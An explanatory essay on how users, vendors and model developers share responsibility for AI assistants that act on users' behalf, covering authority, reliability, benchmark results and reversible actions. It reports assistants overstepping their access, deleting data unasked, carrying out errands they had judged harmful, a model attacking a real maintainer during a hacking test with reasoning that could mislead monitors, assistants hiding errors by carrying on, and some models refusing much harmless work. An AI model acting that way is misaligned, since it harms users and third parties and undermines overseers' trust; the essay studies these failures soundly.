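# How users and vendors share responsibility for safety when delegating authority to AI assistants

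## What it means to give an AI assistant authority to act

An AI assistant is software built on an AI model that answers questions and takes actions for a user through connected accounts and tools. It can send an email from the user's address, move a meeting, change a file or buy something with the user's card. Vendors often call such software an "agent". The older word "chatbot" fits a program that only replies in text.

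When a person lets an AI assistant act on their behalf, is that person responsible for keeping its actions safe, or is the company that built and runs the assistant? If something goes wrong, who is accountable, and to whom?

### From advice to action

A chatbot's mistakes usually pass through a person before they have any effect. If it gives the wrong date for a flight, the user may notice before booking, and even a user who doesn't notice is the one who makes the booking. An assistant with access to the airline account can book the wrong date itself, and the user may first see the error on a receipt, after the airline has charged the card.

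In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that ChatGPT could now carry out tasks on its own computer. One sample request was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Buying the ingredients goes beyond giving advice about the meal because it spends somebody's money.

Delegation means giving another party both a task and the power to act on it. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a letter of complaint, then reads it and mails it themselves, has handed over some work but no power. The user delegates when they connect a mailbox and ask the assistant to send the complaint.

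Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared giving work to the company's newest assistant with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The comparison fits how a person hands over a task and the power to carry it out, but it fits less well when something goes wrong. A chief of staff who makes a mistake can lose the job and owe money to the people it hurt, while an assistant has no job or money to lose. Some person or company connected with the assistant therefore has to pay whatever is owed for its mistakes.

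### Two current products: Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots, the assistant Altman was describing, on 29 September 2026, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it extended access to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects.

An AI assistant can get its access in stages. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, described setting up a dot in the first days after the launch. It started with only a virtual computer (a simulated machine on remote servers) and asked for other tools when a task needed them. To let it reach the files on the user's own Mac, Voorhees had to grant access separately from that Mac. Voorhees liked the pacing and found that the requests did not feel like interruptions, though this is one experienced reviewer's impression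 after a few days. Access also builds up this way. A user who agrees to one sensible request at a time can, within a month, give an assistant access to the mailbox, calendar, shared drive and laptop without ever having decided on that combination.

The December release widened dots' access again. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and US subscribers on the $20 plan can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which asks the user to approve a purchase.

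Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its rival, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), published on a Ukrainian technology site. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day.

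Сизов adds that Muse users commonly connect their email and calendars, and that purchases run through a connector from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Just before the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that Muse would also track spending in those accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. A vendor paid this way gains from a sale even if the user would have been better off without it.

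### One task, from instruction to effect

OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives a small example of what a dot can do. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy (its terms for refunding the difference when a price drops), and starts a refund request once the user approves. Systems of this kind differ in detail, but the task would run roughly as follows.

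The user acts first, perhaps weeks before anything else happens. They connect the mailbox that holds the receipt, set a general aim such as saving money, and decide how much the dot may do alone. OpenAI leaves that last choice to the user, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The user never mentions the television. OpenAI advertises dots that "find ways to help before you ask", and here the dot's only instruction is the general aim.

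The vendor, the company that supplies the assistant, makes the next set of choices. Its software starts the model and assembles the text the model works from: the vendor's instructions, the user's aims and rules, some recent messages, and a list of tools the model may use. The vendor also picks the model and can change it later. Dots ran on OpenAI's strongest model at launch, but in November, Forlini reported, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power. A user who connected a mailbox in October might therefore have a different model reading it in December.

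By itself, the model can only produce text. If the text follows an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a mail search for a receipt from a particular store, the vendor's software treats it as a tool call and can carry it out. The model acts on the outside world only through this software, which the vendor can write to run a call immediately, refuse it, or hold it until the user agrees.

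A model's developer, the company that trained it, heavily influences what text it tends to produce. Suppose the receipt names one version of the television and the sale covers another. One model will tend to produce a question for the user, and another a confident refund claim. OpenAI and Meta develop the models behind their own assistants, but vendor and developer are often separate companies. For example, Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, currently uses a model from Anthropic, another AI company, to review actions that the user's own rules don't cover (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

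The call then reaches a connected service, in this case the mail provider. The vendor's software presents a token, a string of characters that stands for the consent the user gave when connecting the account. The provider checks that the token is valid and covers searching, then returns the receipt. The store's website is also a connected service, and its owner must first decide whether to let AI assistants in at all. Some retailers and service providers ban them, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

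Up to this point, the assistant has only read things. The user then sees the proposed request and approves it, and the vendor's software submits the form. This is the first step that affects the outside world, because the store now has a claim on file in the user's name.

The store clerk who opens the claim is a third party, someone affected by the assistant's act who neither supplied nor used the assistant. The clerk can pay, refuse or ask for more proof, possibly without knowing that software wrote the request. Many third parties have no choice. If the assistant forwards a neighbour's private message to the wrong person, the neighbour learns of it afterwards, if ever.

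If the claim turns out to be for the wrong television, the error may have more than one cause. The developer may have trained a model that guesses too readily. The vendor may have built an approval screen that left out the television's model number, or the user may have approved the claim without looking. The store may have listed two televisions under nearly the same name.

Sometimes there is a deployer between the vendor and the user, meaning an organisation that uses an assistant in its own business or offers it to its customers. An employer whose staff use dots is a deployer, and it makes choices that the staff don't see. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default in eligible company workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. An employee may therefore have an assistant at work because an administrator chose to allow it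 or because no one made a decision about it.

### Permission and authority

An AI assistant's authority is what the user has entitled it to do, and it can be narrower than the assistant's permission, which is what the software technically allows.

A user might connect a mailbox and ask an assistant to sort the messages into folders. Many mail systems treat the trash as a folder, so a program that can file a message can also delete it. The assistant then has permission to delete mail, although the user has given it authority only to sort it. If it deletes four hundred old newsletters to tidy the inbox, it exceeds that authority even though its permissions allow the deletion.

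The mail provider will not catch this, because its computers check the token and the token is valid. The user's request to sort and not delete exists only in a conversation in another company's app. Permission is a list that a machine can check instantly, whereas authority depends on what the user said and what they could fairly have meant by it. Two sensible people could disagree about whether "sort" covers archiving, or whether this user would have minded about the newsletters.

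An assistant's permission to use an account can also outlast its authority to act there. The authority to sort the inbox arguably ends when the inbox is sorted, but the permission lasts until someone withdraws it, and few people disconnect an account after every job.

The limits of authority are even harder to find when an assistant acts unprompted. In another example from OpenAI's announcement, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. A user's general wish to save money plausibly entitles the assistant to look. It is much less clear that it entitles the assistant to cancel the contract and sign a new one, even if the connected accounts allow both.

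One way to close the gap between permission and authority is to reduce the permission, for instance by connecting an account that can read but not change anything. That works where the connected service offers such a division, and the mailbox example shows that it may not. Another way is to write a mandate, which records what the user authorised, including limits and conditions, so that software can check a proposed action against it. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, treats permission and authority separately, with one heading for access and permissions and another for the review and approval of actions. The company also lets users set their own rules, which come close to a mandate. But a rule only helps with the cases its writer thought of, and the user who asked for sorted mail did not think of the trash.

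### Legal, design and operational responsibility

"Responsibility" for an assistant's mistake can mean any of three things. Legal responsibility means being bound by what the assistant did or having to compensate for the harm. Design responsibility is the duty to build the assistant and its controls so that foreseeable errors do little damage. Operational responsibility is the duty to set the assistant's access, monitor it, stop it and repair its errors while it is in use.

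The vendor and the model developer are mostly responsible for design. Responsibility for operation is more divided. OpenAI's guide explains that the user of a dot can review its work and pause it at any time. The vendor runs the servers and can switch off a faulty feature for everyone, which no user can do. Legal responsibility depends on local law and may fall on a party who neither built the assistant nor was watching it.

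An invented case shows how three kinds of responsibility can fall to different parties. A letting agency buys an assistant to answer its shared mailbox and hires an IT contractor to look after it. The vendor designed the assistant to pick the first recipient whose surname matches and to send attachments without a check. The contractor agreed to read the activity log every day but has not opened it for two weeks. In that time the assistant sends seven tenants' bank statements to other people with the same surnames. The vendor is responsible for the design failure and the contractor for the operational failure. The tenants, who have never heard of either company, claim compensation from the agency because they trusted it with their papers.

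The vendor is responsible for the bad matching rule despite the contractor's neglect, because a vendor can foresee both that two people will share a surname and that somebody will leave a log unread. The contractor is also responsible, because checking the log on the first day would have limited the leak to one tenant instead of seven. The agency cannot turn the tenants away by blaming its suppliers. Under European data-protection law, when a company and its supplier are both responsible for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from either, and the one who pays can then recover the other's share.

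The tenants' loss is a fixed sum, so each euro the vendor pays towards it is one the agency doesn't have to pay. Duties have no fixed total, so the vendor and the contractor can each have failed completely. Many courts reduce what an injured person recovers when that person's own carelessness added to the loss. This could count against the agency if it sued the vendor over its own costs, since it had left the log to a contractor and never checked. It would not reduce the tenants' claims, because they had done nothing careless.

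## Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what an assistant can achieve when things go well. Reliability is how consistently it achieves it across repeated and varied attempts, including for a user who words the request oddly. Safety is how seldom, and how mildly, its use causes harm, including when it fails. The letting agency could have tried its assistant for a week before buying it and seen every email reach the right tenant. That trial would have tested capability, but the agency would have learned almost nothing about the matching rule that later leaked seven bank statements.

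An assistant can be capable of a task but far from reliable at it. If it completes the task in 60% of attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is good enough for a demonstration, but an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. Safety is a separate property, because an assistant can fail often without hurting anyone, or hurt someone while doing exactly what its user asked.

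### Two assistants that pay bills

A small firm could choose between two assistants to pay its bills. The first fails on one bill in ten, but it flags the unpaid bill, and the owner spends about $3 worth of time paying it by hand. The second fails on only one bill in a thousand, but each failure sends $4,000 to a stranger's account, and the firm never gets the money back. The expected loss per bill is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost, which is about $0.30 for the first assistant and $4 for the second.

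| | Clumsy assistant | Destructive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bills paid correctly | 90% | 99.9% |
| Cost of one failure | $3 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss per bill | 0.1 × $3 = $0.30 | 0.001 × $4,000 = $4 |
| Expected loss over 1,000 bills | $300 | $4,000 |

The destructive assistant is more capable and more reliable, but its failures cost its owner about thirteen times as much as the other assistant's. It would be the less expensive of the two if a flagged bill cost more than $40 to sort out, as it might where a missed deadline brings a late fee. The comparison therefore depends on what failures cost the owner, which a success rate doesn't measure.

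An owner who pays 100 bills a year with the destructive assistant has about a 90% chance of a year without a failure, and will probably recommend it to friends. A vendor whose customers pay ten million bills a year should expect about 10,000 lost payments. The vendor can therefore know the failure rate long before most of its customers have reason to suspect a problem. Rare but serious losses seem to be normal for assistants that act. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods for measuring dependability, describes most of their failures as benign and a few as catastrophic.

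### What repetition does to a small risk

Even a small error rate can make failure likely when an assistant takes many actions. If a task has eight steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Likewise, if each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An assistant that watches a mailbox and a calendar all day could take 1,000 actions within weeks.

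Both results assume that errors are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real errors often share a cause. Suppose the 90% is an average over ten firms, and the assistant always works with nine firms' accounting software and never with the tenth's. A firm picked at random then has a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, rather than the 43% that independence implies, but the tenth firm gets eight failures out of eight. The average number of failures is the same. When errors are correlated, a few users have most of the failures, or all users have them at once if the shared cause is a bad update from the vendor.

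Safety checks are weaker when they tend to miss the same errors that the original work makes. A check that catches nine errors in ten cuts a 10% error rate to 1% only if it misses errors at random. If the same model does the work and the checking, it may well misread an invoice both times.

Sometimes one error leads directly to the next. *CONTRA* (2026), a study that searched for settings in which personal assistants misbehave, describes an assistant that sent a message to the wrong person and then made things worse by sending many follow-up emails. Multiplying probabilities as if such errors were independent underestimates the damage.

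### How an assistant does harm

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides risks into three categories. "Misaligned goals" means the assistant pursues the wrong objective, as when a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. "Execution errors" are mistakes in carrying out a task the assistant understood, such as giving a wrong medication dose. "Harmful instructions" are requests that do damage if the assistant follows them. Much of the responsibility for harmful instructions plainly falls on whoever gave them, but responsibility is harder to divide when the user meant well.

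For those cases, it helps to split OpenAI's category of misaligned goals into misunderstanding, deception by a third party and misalignment itself, because they call for different remedies. Counting execution errors, a well-meaning user faces four kinds of failure.

More capability does most for faulty execution. A model that is better at arithmetic and at reading forms will send fewer wrong amounts.

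Greater capability does less to prevent misread intent. A better model can guess more accurately what the user wants, but the instruction may not contain the answer, as with the user who asked for sorted mail and never thought about the trash. The assistants in *CONTRA* occasionally interpreted vague instructions in extreme ways and deleted files or messages in bulk without asking. The remedy is for the assistant to ask the user at the right moment, and whether it does depends heavily on how the vendor trained and set it up.

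In prompt injection, an attacker puts text on a web page or in an email so that the assistant will treat it as an instruction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how assistants fail, found that safety training reduced this kind of vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. The assistants tested in *LiveClawBench* (2026) were better at rejecting attacks that looked suspicious than at handling risks hidden in normal work.

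An assistant can also understand a task and carry it out competently, yet still push past a limit. Greater capability may make this worse, since a stronger model can find more ways around an obstacle. Much of the unsafe behaviour in *LiveClawBench* came from capable assistants doing too much to finish the job, such as gathering private information from several services or changing lasting records. *FORTIS* (2026) tested whether models keep to the least access a task requires. On one set of queries, failure rates ranged from 45% to 67% across model families, and more capable models did not consistently do better. It concludes that system designers shouldn't rely on a model's own reading of its instructions to limit what it is permitted to do. This supports design responsibility, because only the vendor and the connected services can build a limit that holds whatever the model does.

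### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks involving web research and files, and 26 simulated airline cases in which the assistant could change bookings and issue refunds. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

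They measure consistency separately from capability. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Suppose two assistants both have a 60% success rate. One that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1 on every task, while one that succeeds 60% of the time at each task scores 0.04. The first is easy to work with because users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

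Over those two years of releases, models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on the airline cases and barely at all on the general tasks. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Stronger models have come out since, so current levels probably differ, but the study gives little reason to assume that reliability rises as fast as capability.

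The safety results were better. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules in the airline cases, and most violations were mild or moderate. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. To compute safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1, with each violation's severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave this figure out of the overall reliability score because an average could make an assistant look safe even if it did something catastrophic 1% of the time.

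Even so, the formula can rate the destructive bill-payer as safer than the clumsy one. If every failure counts as a violation, the clumsy assistant scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975, and the destructive one scores 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999. This happens because the worst harm counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the owner's losses differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The Princeton team also reports severity separately, which would reveal the difference. A buyer who sees only a combined safety score should ask how much the worst case counts toward it.

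### When a model can name the harm and does it anyway

Airline rules are explicit, but the danger in an everyday errand may become clear only when two facts are combined. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such errands. In one, an email asks the assistant to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. The request and each page are harmless on their own. A test that scored only task completion would count the booking as a success.

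Every errand also had a harmless version, for example with the tub at 32 °C, so that an assistant couldn't look safe by refusing everything. General-purpose models from the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families completed at least 92% of the harmless versions. They also carried out the harmful version in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on how much reasoning it could write out before acting. Claude and GPT models did so in at most 3.6% of runs, but some were safer because they did less overall. In three of the five Claude and GPT set-ups, the assistant finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless errands. Users may well switch to a less cautious assistant if theirs leaves a third of the work undone.

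Missing information explains little of this, since the models nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact. Zhou and colleagues also showed some DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With extended reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful errands. When acting, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful errands, and the same model had answered "stop" for more than four-fifths of those it carried out.

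When the user's instruction included a sentence mentioning the pregnancy and the water temperature, the general-purpose models completed the harmful booking in only 1% to 22% of runs. The same sentence was much less effective in the email. One DeepSeek model without extended reasoning still made the booking in 58% of runs, compared with 8% when the user had said it. This supports giving the user some operational responsibility, because a user who knows of a hazard can easily mention it. But people often delegate so that they don't have to read the client's record. A vendor can add a general reminder to check for danger, which cut harmful bookings from 78% to 56% in the same DeepSeek model. The errands ran on invented websites, once per version, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use.

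A gap between answers and actions also appeared in a much more serious case. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the Institute's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and gave the model more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often.

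Six of the seven models in that comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

These were extreme conditions. The task was to break into systems, and the testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Users can't infer from the result how likely an assistant is to mishandle a restaurant booking. But it does undercut the easy safety check of asking a model what it would do. It also complicates monitoring, because the model often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor reading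 such reasoning may accept it. A vendor that relies on monitoring therefore needs to check the model's actions as well as its explanations.

### Do safety scores only measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on around half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability and the computing power used in training. If that were true of all safety benchmarks, a vendor's safety score would in effect be a capability score, and a buyer could pick the most capable assistant.

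An assistant that issues fewer wrong refunds because it is better at arithmetic is safer for the person who might be harmed. Every model that *SEAM* tested both with and without extended reasoning did less harm with it, and one model's rate of harm fell from 92% to 47%. The objection has more force against a vendor that presents such a gain as the result of special safety work.

It is weaker as buying advice, because capability predicts safety poorly across the models on sale. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Within a company, the correlation between capability and safety was weak on a scale from −1 to +1, averaging −0.14 on tests of misaligned behaviour and +0.26 on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to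 break its rules. A company's training and testing seem to matter a good deal, which is a reason to hold the company responsible for the result.

Small tests of assistants that take actions also suggest that more capable models are not necessarily safer. In *LiveClawBench*, the most capable model scored 51 out of 100 for safety, while two less capable models scored about 59, but these scores were based on only 12 cases. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), how well each of six models did a task had little relation to how safely it did so.

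A similar objection to measuring reliability separately is that a model that is always right is also consistent, so enough capability would make the measurement pointless. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Faster progress could narrow that gap, but it would not solve the problem of vague instructions. The user may not have decided what the right action is, in which case there is no correct answer for the model to reach every time.

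### What vendors publish and what a buyer can know

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls the Spec a target and acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully meet it, partly, it says, because training can't cover every situation and a model may behave differently in new ones. It also released a set of test scenarios and a chart of how well successive models comply. These describe the model, but OpenAI points out that the product people use also includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

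Some vendors also publish analyses of their failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic then tested two newer models in a simulation of the incident and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates it called concerning. Such disclosure is useful, but a buyer can't use these results to calculate the risk of an assistant that has different safeguards and sorts email.

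The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Wajo, a company that sells an assistant called Fo, tested its own product on simulated errands with traps, such as a user who seems to want an email sent but hasn't agreed to it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fo completed 71% of errands and did nothing the user hadn't agreed to in 94% of the trap runs. Three models with the same tools and only a one-sentence instruction completed 50% to 64% of errands and avoided unapproved actions in 59% to 75% of the trap runs. With Fo's safety checks on, the model still produced much the same unrequested emails, but the software held them back and asked the user. Users therefore had to answer more questions, and in the matched cases where acting was right, Fo went ahead slightly less often than the three models.

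Wajo designed the test, ran it and judged the results, so a buyer should treat the comparison with some caution. The company's researchers read the violations that their graders had flagged and found no clear harm by Fo in 172 trap runs, but by the usual 95% standard, that result is still compatible with clear harm in as many as 1.7% of such runs. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without harm. No household will run that many tests before connecting its bank account, but a vendor with a million users could collect that many ordinary runs in a day.

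Outsiders can't easily supply the missing evidence. Olieslagers and colleagues wanted to compare Fo with its closest commercial rivals but found no way to run them on the same tasks, because those assistants work only inside their makers' own services. Wajo itself has not measured how often Fo causes these harms for real users. A buyer can learn something about an assistant's capability and reliability by giving it low-stakes jobs, then repeating and rewording them. But to learn the rate of rare, severe harm, the buyer depends on what the vendor chooses to measure and publish.

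Even a good published score may not apply to the assistant a buyer gets. In *SEAM*, two builds of the same DeepSeek model, both set to reason at length, completed the harmful tasks in 52% and 17.5% of runs. A vendor can also change models after launch, as OpenAI did for some of its dots' tasks, so the model that was tested may not be the one handling a user's mail.

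## Reversible and irreversible actions

A buyer who can't find out how often an assistant will fail can still limit the harm from a failure by deciding which actions the assistant may take alone. That harm depends largely on whether the mistake is reversible. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in time and with little loss or trouble for everyone affected.

That definition sets four tests: someone must be able to restore the earlier state, cheaply, before it is too late, and for everyone affected, not only the user. Computer scientists often apply only the first. In classical planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. By that standard, a mistaken bank transfer is reversible even if recovering the money takes two years and a lawsuit.

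### Five hard cases

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | At what cost? | Within what time? | For everyone affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes, as of the last backup | A few minutes | Until the backup expires | Usually |
| Sending an email to the wrong person | No, once it arrives | An apology or worse | Seconds, if the provider delays sending | No |
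| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Sometimes | Up to the full fare | Often 24 hours | Usually |
| Paying by card and disputing the charge | Often, for the buyer | Paperwork | Weeks | No, the seller may lose out |
| Disclosing a secret | No | Depends on the secret | None | No |

The deleted file passes all four tests if the backup is recent. The email fails because deleting a sent message, which many mail programs allow, doesn't remove what the recipient has read. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scheme for classifying assistants' actions that counts delivery to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message.

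US rules require airlines to let travellers either hold a fare or cancel a booking free of charge for 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away. A ticket labelled "non-refundable" may therefore be fully reversible for the first day and irreversible after that.

A successful card dispute can refund the buyer for an assistant's mistake, but it doesn't eliminate the loss. The bank usually takes the money back from the seller, a third party who may already have shipped the goods.

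Some leaks are easier to repair than others. If a password leaks, the user can change it, which makes the old one useless if nobody has exploited it yet. The user has no similar way to repair the leak of a medical diagnosis.

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish restoration from compensation. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the ability to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Compensation produces an acceptable substitute at a limited, knowable cost, such as a refund minus a $20 fee.

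### Reversibility depends on preparation

The same action can be reversible for one user and permanent for another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab without submitting, and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome) and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. When the web page had saved every edit on the user's computer, the text came back in all three browsers. An assistant therefore can't tell from the command alone whether closing a tab will permanently delete the user's text.

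A system usually has to prepare for an undo before it acts, because the action may destroy the information the undo needs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which nothing can reconstruct afterwards. The paper's system therefore requires each tool to save whatever its undo will need before making a change, so the tool that deletes the database first copies its contents.

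Real losses also depend heavily on what the user or vendor had saved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to repair, often with a version-control command that restored an earlier copy. Another 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss, such as personal data with no backup. People probably report permanent losses more often than minor ones, so these shares don't describe mistakes in general.

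Even a good backup only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the backup expires. In the reports that covered whether users noticed, 83% noticed at once, 10% found out later, and 8% remained unaware. In 68% of the cases where the assistant's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't count on it to start the recovery.

### Why irreversibility calls for extra caution

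A large loss is a reason for caution whether or not it is permanent. Irreversibility is a separate reason, which economists worked out for land and investment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. If people leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they build, they can't restore it. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value, which economists call option value, because people can use what they learn in the meantime. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, similarly found that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

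The argument applies to something as small as an assistant clearing out old files. Suppose that deleting a finished project would save $60 in storage fees over the next year. There is a 10% chance that the client reopens the project, in which case the files are worth $500, and the user will know within a month. The expected gains are:

- Delete now: $60.
- Keep the files all year: 0.1 × $500 = $50.
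- Wait a month, paying $5 for storage, then decide: 0.9 × $55 + 0.1 × $500 = $99.50.

An assistant that compared only the first two choices would delete the files, but waiting is worth $39.50 more than deleting now. This difference is the option value. The files are worth $500 to a returning client in every calculation, and the figures are plain averages, so the option value doesn't come from a larger loss or depend on the user disliking risk.

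Waiting has no option value if the user will learn nothing useful in the meantime. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The last seat on a flight may sell while an assistant holds off on buying it, so extra caution doesn't always mean doing nothing. An assistant has an advantage over Arrow and Fisher's developer because the user often already has the missing information. The assistant can ask which date the user meant, which interrupts the user only once.

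### A rule for when to ask

An assistant should ask before acting if the loss it can expect to prevent by asking is greater than the burden of interrupting the user, or pqL > c. Here p is the chance that the proposed action is an error, q is the chance that the user catches the error when asked, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the burden of the interruption.

Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user stops a share q of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L, plus the interruption. Asking is better when

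p × q × L > c.

Suppose p is 1%, q is 50% and c is $1. For a non-refundable $600 flight, the left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × $600 = $3, so the assistant should ask. If the ticket is flexible and correcting a mistake costs a $20 change fee, the left side is $0.10, so the assistant should book the flight and tell the user. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when the potential loss exceeds $200.

The catch rate q falls as the assistant asks more questions, because people stop reading them. If q drops to 10%, the saving on the $600 flight falls to $0.60 and the rule no longer favours asking, even though the flight is as risky as before. Asking about every $20 fee therefore makes the user less safe when the assistant reaches the $600 flight, and c should include that harm. Zhong and colleagues found that some users had switched off approval prompts altogether to avoid answering hundreds per session.

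The rule accounts for reversibility through L, which should be the loss that remains after any attempt to undo the action. If the user can cancel the $600 flight free of charge for 24 hours and has an 80% chance of spotting a wrong date before then, L falls to 0.2 × $600 = $120. Asking then saves only $0.60, so the assistant should book, send a clear notice and let the user cancel. If waiting would bring useful information, L should also include the lost option value. It should include other people's losses too, or the assistant will ask too rarely about actions that hurt someone else.

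Neither the vendor nor the user has all the information needed to decide when an assistant should ask before acting. The vendor can estimate the assistant's error rate from mistakes across many users, while the user knows better what a missed flight would cost. One practical solution is for the vendor to make that estimate and let the user set the amount of money above which the assistant must ask.

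Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that needs no such estimates. An assistant acts freely if an action has no outside effect. If it can restore the earlier state, it acts and then notifies the user. If it can only compensate for the effect, it asks first or stays within a budget the user approved in advance. If recovery needs human help or unlimited effort, it asks every time. It never takes an irreversible action on its own.

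This policy is simpler to apply, but it treats sending a thank-you note to an outsider the same as publishing someone's medical record. Waghmare and Sufi tested a version of it on 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. It would have paused the assistant 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. The classes are also open to dispute. Sufi, working with an AI's suggestions, reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the project's draft class for only 75.

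### Designs that make actions reversible

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and to make backups before taking irreversible steps. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. OpenAI describes this guidance as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly. Software outside the model can make actions reversible more dependably than this guidance can.

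The simplest designs postpone the irreversible step. An assistant can draft a message and let the user send it, or a mail program can wait 30 seconds before sending each message, so that an "undo" button can still cancel it.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for designing assistants around undo. They argued that people find it much easier to judge the result of an action than to check proposed code beforehand. An assistant could therefore act first, provided the user can reverse the action or its possible damage is limited. They proposed keeping a local copy of an email so that its deletion can be undone. They noted that a sent email can't be recalled after a certain time, so they proposed limiting the possible damage, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it.

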